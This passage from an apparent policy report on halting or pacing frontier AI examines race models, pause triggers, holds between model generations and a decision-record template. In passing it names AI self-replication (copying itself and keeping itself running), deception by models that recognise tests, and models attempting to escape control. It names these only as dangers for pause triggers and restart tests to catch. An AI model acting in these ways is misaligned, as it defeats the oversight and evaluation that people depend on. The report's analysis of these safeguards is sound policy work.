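1. Each player deploys if leading is better than following. The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out. Leading is better whenever V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.
2. A player with no rival would deploy only if the leader's payoff were positive, which requires V to be above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π].
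3. If V lies between these two values, each player rushes to deploy despite expecting to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose, with invented figures, that S is 0, π is 0.8 and I is 10.

| Value of AGI at which | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading becomes better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The leader expects to break even | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Both players together expect to break even | 62.5 | 112.5 |

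If V is 25 and D is 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so both try to lead. If D is 200, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 40, so leading is still better by 10. Raising D, the damage from a catastrophe, therefore widens the suicide region without making either side more careful.

The pressure is greater if each player thinks it is safer than its rival. If a player puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, deploying first also seems to that player to reduce the chance of catastrophe. With D at 100, this adds 10 to the advantage of leading, enough to justify deploying an AGI of almost no value. This "saviour premium", as Tan calls it, grows with D, so the people most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to race.

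Neither threshold depends on volatility, because both come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. The model assumes that a player who postpones becomes the follower, and it doesn't calculate what postponing is worth. But if neither player deployed, each would get 0, which is better than losing 10 or 20. The conclusion therefore depends on the rival deploying regardless of what the first player does.

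### Limited disasters, liability and shared prizes

Tan doubts the common expectation that a limited disaster would frighten the competitors into slowing down. If they conclude only that D is larger, the threshold value at which they deploy stays at 12.5, or falls if they think themselves safer than their rivals. But they could also learn from a disaster that AI is more likely to fail than they had thought. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 20, because a failed AGI wins no prize. Tan also accepts that a severe enough disaster could slow them by leading governments to change the payoffs.

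Liability is one way to change them. The leader would deposit money in advance and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader can lose this money, so it doesn't cancel out, and postponing becomes attractive again. In the example, a penalty equal to D raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. A penalty of 2D raises it to 62.5, where the two players' combined gains cover their combined losses.

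Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The formula may overstate the sum needed, though, because it applies the penalty only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned, whereas under the scheme as Tan describes it, the leader loses the deposit after any uncertified deployment. A certain loss of 40 would deter the leader as much as a 20% chance of losing 200. Even this lower sum is probably unaffordable for a catastrophe that kills everyone, but smaller deposits would still raise the threshold somewhat.

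The other remedy is to share the prize through a *windfall clause*, in which each competitor agrees in advance to give the others part of its gains if it wins. In the example, the threshold would again be 62.5 if S were 0.4, and nobody would gain by being first if S were 0.5. The winner might refuse to pay, so the agreement would need an enforcer that the winner couldn't ignore.

### Does the winner take everything?

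So far, second place in the AI industry seems to be worth something. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Several of the US companies sell similar products. In the example with V at 25, players stop gaining from being first once the follower's share reaches a quarter.

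Takeoff could change this by making a lead of a few months too large to close. S could therefore be fairly large now and close to zero later. If so, companies have more reason to accept a halt, or a binding promise of one, before takeoff is well under way than afterward.

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop the assumption that a rival will carry on regardless. One of them, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress equals the added risk of disaster. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. In one example, doubling the initial danger brings the stopping point forward from 3.5 units of progress to 1.7, so the size of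 the danger matters, contrary to Tan's result.

This restraint depends on good information and some trust. If firms notice a stop only after a long delay, both may race until disaster strikes, because the first firm to stop falls behind before its rival responds. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is probably reckless. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

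Pauses are temporary in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which is closer to a halt as defined here. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, as a fraction of the fastest possible development, and disaster can strike only while AI is ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the *effective hazard*, and find three cases:

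- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, a safe pace can last and an all-out race can't.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research half as fast as development, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research is 90% as fast, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with it has to slow down less.

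In the middle case, a firm that slows down alone can end up worse off. In one example, the leading firm gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival races, compared with 0.3448 if it races. Secrecy also makes cooperation harder, because the longer a firm can hide its internal models, the larger the lead it can build by cheating before its rival finds out.

Tan's warning therefore applies best to rivals who can't see or don't trust each other, and to prizes that can't be shared. Fudenberg and Koh also count a disaster only as an end to profits, so decision makers who care about lives should find restraint easier than the firms in their model do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the pressure created by the contest itself from the pressure that arises because others bear part of the risk, and a government needs different remedies for each.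 Anyone who plans to wait should find out whether rivals could verify a halt, including one that covers unreleased models.

### When the next decision maker rejects the plan

Even without a rival, a later halt can fail because the person who must order it no longer agrees with the plan. Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if people would choose it today but wouldn't follow it when the time came, even though nothing unexpected had happened.

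In the earlier example of the weak report, with h at zero, waiting for the report has an expected loss of 7.5, compared with 8 for halting now, because the decision maker will halt if the probability of danger rises to 13%. But suppose an election is near when the report arrives, and the official in charge treats the loss from a halt as 15 instead of 8, and so continues at 13%. The expected loss from waiting is then 10, and halting at the start would have been better.

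The official is right to apply a higher threshold next month if a halt will do more harm to society by then, and the multi-period rule already allows for that. But if the added harm will fall only on the official, today's decision maker should expect the plan to fail and include this in f.

*Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020) shows that the problem can arise even if nobody's interests change. In its model, society chooses how intensively to use a risky technology, and disaster becomes more likely once total past use passes an unknown tipping point. If society would know immediately that it had passed that point, it would stick to its original plan. Otherwise, it would like to commit to low use later, because that makes survival more likely and the future more valuable, but over time it revises the plan and uses the technology more than it intended.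 AI could easily be such a case, since the point of no return might pass without anyone noticing.

Martimort and Guillouet's remedy is a cap that nobody may change for a fixed period, such as the four-year ban on genetically modified crops that Switzerland adopted in 2017. It's most useful when people are unlikely to pass the tipping point early on, because that is when they would otherwise increase their use too quickly. But regulators can't adjust a fixed cap when they learn something new. Austria, for example, banned nuclear power in 1978, before greenhouse gases were a major concern. Regulators can adjust an adaptive speed limit, but it works only if they still want to enforce it.

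As a compromise, a government could permit the training of frontier models for three months at a time, so that training stops unless an official signs a renewal. An official who wanted to ignore an alarm would then have to do so openly. This rule alone would make a halt more likely to become permanent through inaction, so the law could also end each halt after 90 days unless an official renews it.

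### Conditional pauses

A *conditional pause* is a rule, agreed in advance, that development must stop if an AI system reaches a set level of danger in standard tests, and may resume only when the developer can show that the danger is under control. For example, the rule might require a stop once a model can complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running.

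Supporters prefer a conditional pause to an immediate halt because researchers would have more capable models to study during the pause. The evidence of danger would also be clearer, so the public might accept a longer pause, and companies could agree to the rule without giving up anything they are doing now. In the break-even formula, a conditional pause amounts to waiting while trying to keep f low. It has the same main weakness as waiting, which is that h may already be too high.

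Companies can also avoid a trigger by arguing about whether they have reached it, as the dispute over whether Anthropic had reached its own warning threshold shows. When a threshold is open to interpretation, the debate can continue until it is too late for the answer to matter. Amodei has said of building AI safely that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but a trigger that depends on one executive's belief is even easier to avoid.

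The trigger could also come too late. If a halt takes three months to carry out and AI is progressing at three times the ordinary pace, AI will advance by nine months' worth of ordinary progress before the halt takes effect. At eight times the pace, it will advance by two years' worth. The trigger has to be set at least that far below the dangerous level, so it will look premature to many people when it goes off.

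The measurement needed to trigger a halt may also not exist. Companies can't pause at a given level of deceptiveness, for instance, if nobody can reliably measure deception in a model that recognises tests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that disputes over which models to block are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. Lifland still wants governments to be able to block models, but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than wait for models to cross capability thresholds. Inspectors can probably count chips more reliably than they can measure danger, but a cap becomes less effective as better methods let companies do more with the same chips.

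Most of these problems with triggers have partial remedies. The rule can name the test and the outside organisation that runs it, and include a margin for the time a halt takes. It can also treat a missing result as one that triggers a halt, so that a company can't keep training by failing to finish its tests.

### Building the capacity before deciding to use it

*Radical optionality* is the idea that governments should now build the capacity to regulate AI and decide later whether to use it. This could include hiring experts, requiring companies to report what they are training, and protecting whistleblowers. These measures would make a later halt more likely to work and would help officials recognise if a halt was unnecessary, so people who disagree about halting can support them for different reasons.

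More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies have asked for something similar. Their July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that society "may need the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. It doesn't ask for a slowdown now. It also admits that the world lacks those tools today, which matters for anyone who wants to wait.

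Readers of the newsletter AI Frontiers raised several objections to radical optionality. One welcomed the separation between building the capacity and using it, but thought deciding when to use it would be harder than building it. Others pointed out that regulators need records of what happened, which companies may not have kept, and that most of the proposed tools work only after harm has occurred. A reader also noted that the Supreme Court had ruled in June that the Federal Trade Commission is no longer independent of the president, which makes it harder to keep a stable expert staff.

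The objection about harm is serious for an irreversible catastrophe. Reporting rules and courts do little to prevent one unless officials can also stop a training run before it finishes. The first capacity to build is therefore the ability to see what companies are training, followed by the legal power and practical means to stop it. Broader expertise is useful, but it lowers f only if it helps someone monitor training or stop it.

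The ability to halt may also decay if officials never use it. Staff leave, companies move their computers abroad, and the chips that inspectors learned to monitor go out of date. Regular drills would reveal this decay and give opponents of a halt evidence that officials can end one.

### What companies had done by December 2026

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators access similar to employees', which makes it easier to see what a halt would need to cover.

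In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but proposes laws to limit the pace. He also announces that Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the delay.

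Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's decision to stop one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is short because Anthropic's research can continue. Its staff and AI agents can still improve methods, which the next model will benefit from when its training starts.

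Amodei also proposes a minimum time between finishing a frontier model and using it to develop better ones. He calls this a "waiting period", but this report calls it a *hold* because it uses "waiting" to mean continuing development. His proposed law would require 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic is trying 14 days voluntarily. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such holds would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's median estimates. All the figures assume that the holds apply throughout takeoff.

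| Length of hold | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

A hold applies to every new model, so it slows the loop in which AI improves AI and has more effect than the delay to pretraining. Companies can still do research with their previous model during a hold, and that model is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from one group's model of takeoff, so they don't confirm each other, and both have wide ranges.

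Critics on one side think this is far too little. Häggström dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Even over six more generations of models, they would add up to only 12 weeks. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than that lead.

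Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects instead to who is in charge. Karpf argues that Anthropic has a strong interest in the rules for slowing down because it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company may be sincere, but outsiders cannot rely on that.

The six-week delay achieves little in itself. It is more useful as evidence that a leading company can hold back a major training run while its rivals continue. But Anthropic chose the timing and length itself. Stopping all frontier research on a government's orders during an alarm would be much harder, and nobody has tried it.

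### Writing the decision down

A decision maker can make a later halt more likely by recording what they have decided and what would change their mind. The hardest entry to work out is the *last safe date*, the latest day on which someone could order a halt and still expect it to be in time. This date depends on h, how long a halt takes, and whether the halt will work.

Suppose that h, the chance of passing the point of no return, is 5% a month and the chance of a halt sticking is 20%. In the break-even example, waiting is worthwhile until the total no-return chance reaches 30%, which takes about seven months. If a halt takes three months to carry out, a government that starts waiting on 1 December has to order one by 1 April. If there is also a 10% chance that the later halt will fail, the limit on the total no-return chance drops to 22%, and the government has to order the halt by about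 1 February. h could rise quickly during takeoff, which would make the deadline earlier still.

The record below is for an imaginary government that makes the more cautious assumption.

| Item | Example entry | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Wait until 25 January 2027. Companies may continue training. | Officials describe the choice as "no decision yet", so nobody has to defend it. |
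| Next evidence | Outside evaluators estimate the pace of progress, including unreleased models, by 15 January. | The estimate is late, or companies have removed the figures that matter. |
| Trigger | Halt if the pace is at least three times its 2024 level, or if no estimate arrives by 22 January. | Someone proposes a new measure or threshold after seeing the result. |
| Last safe date | Order any halt by 1 February. | A drill takes longer than three months, or a new estimate of h puts the date in the past. |
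| Person responsible | A named official who can order a halt alone, with a named deputy. Neither has a financial interest in an AI company. | The official needs someone else's permission, or leaves without a successor. |
| Restart condition | End the halt when outside testers confirm that companies can detect and stop attempts by their models to escape control, or after 90 days unless the official renews it. | Nobody can run the tests during a halt, or officials add conditions after companies have met the original ones. |
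| Review date | 25 January, even if nothing has happened. Permission to train lapses on 1 February without a signed renewal. | The date passes without a new written decision, or officials renew automatically. |

If the government chooses to halt instead, it needs the same seven entries, but the main danger is that the halt becomes permanent. The next evidence should be something researchers can obtain without training a stronger model. The trigger becomes the result that would end the halt early, and the last safe date becomes the day after which restarting would be much harder, perhaps because research teams had begun to break up. An official who renews the halt should have to state in writing what they expect to learn in the next 90 days.
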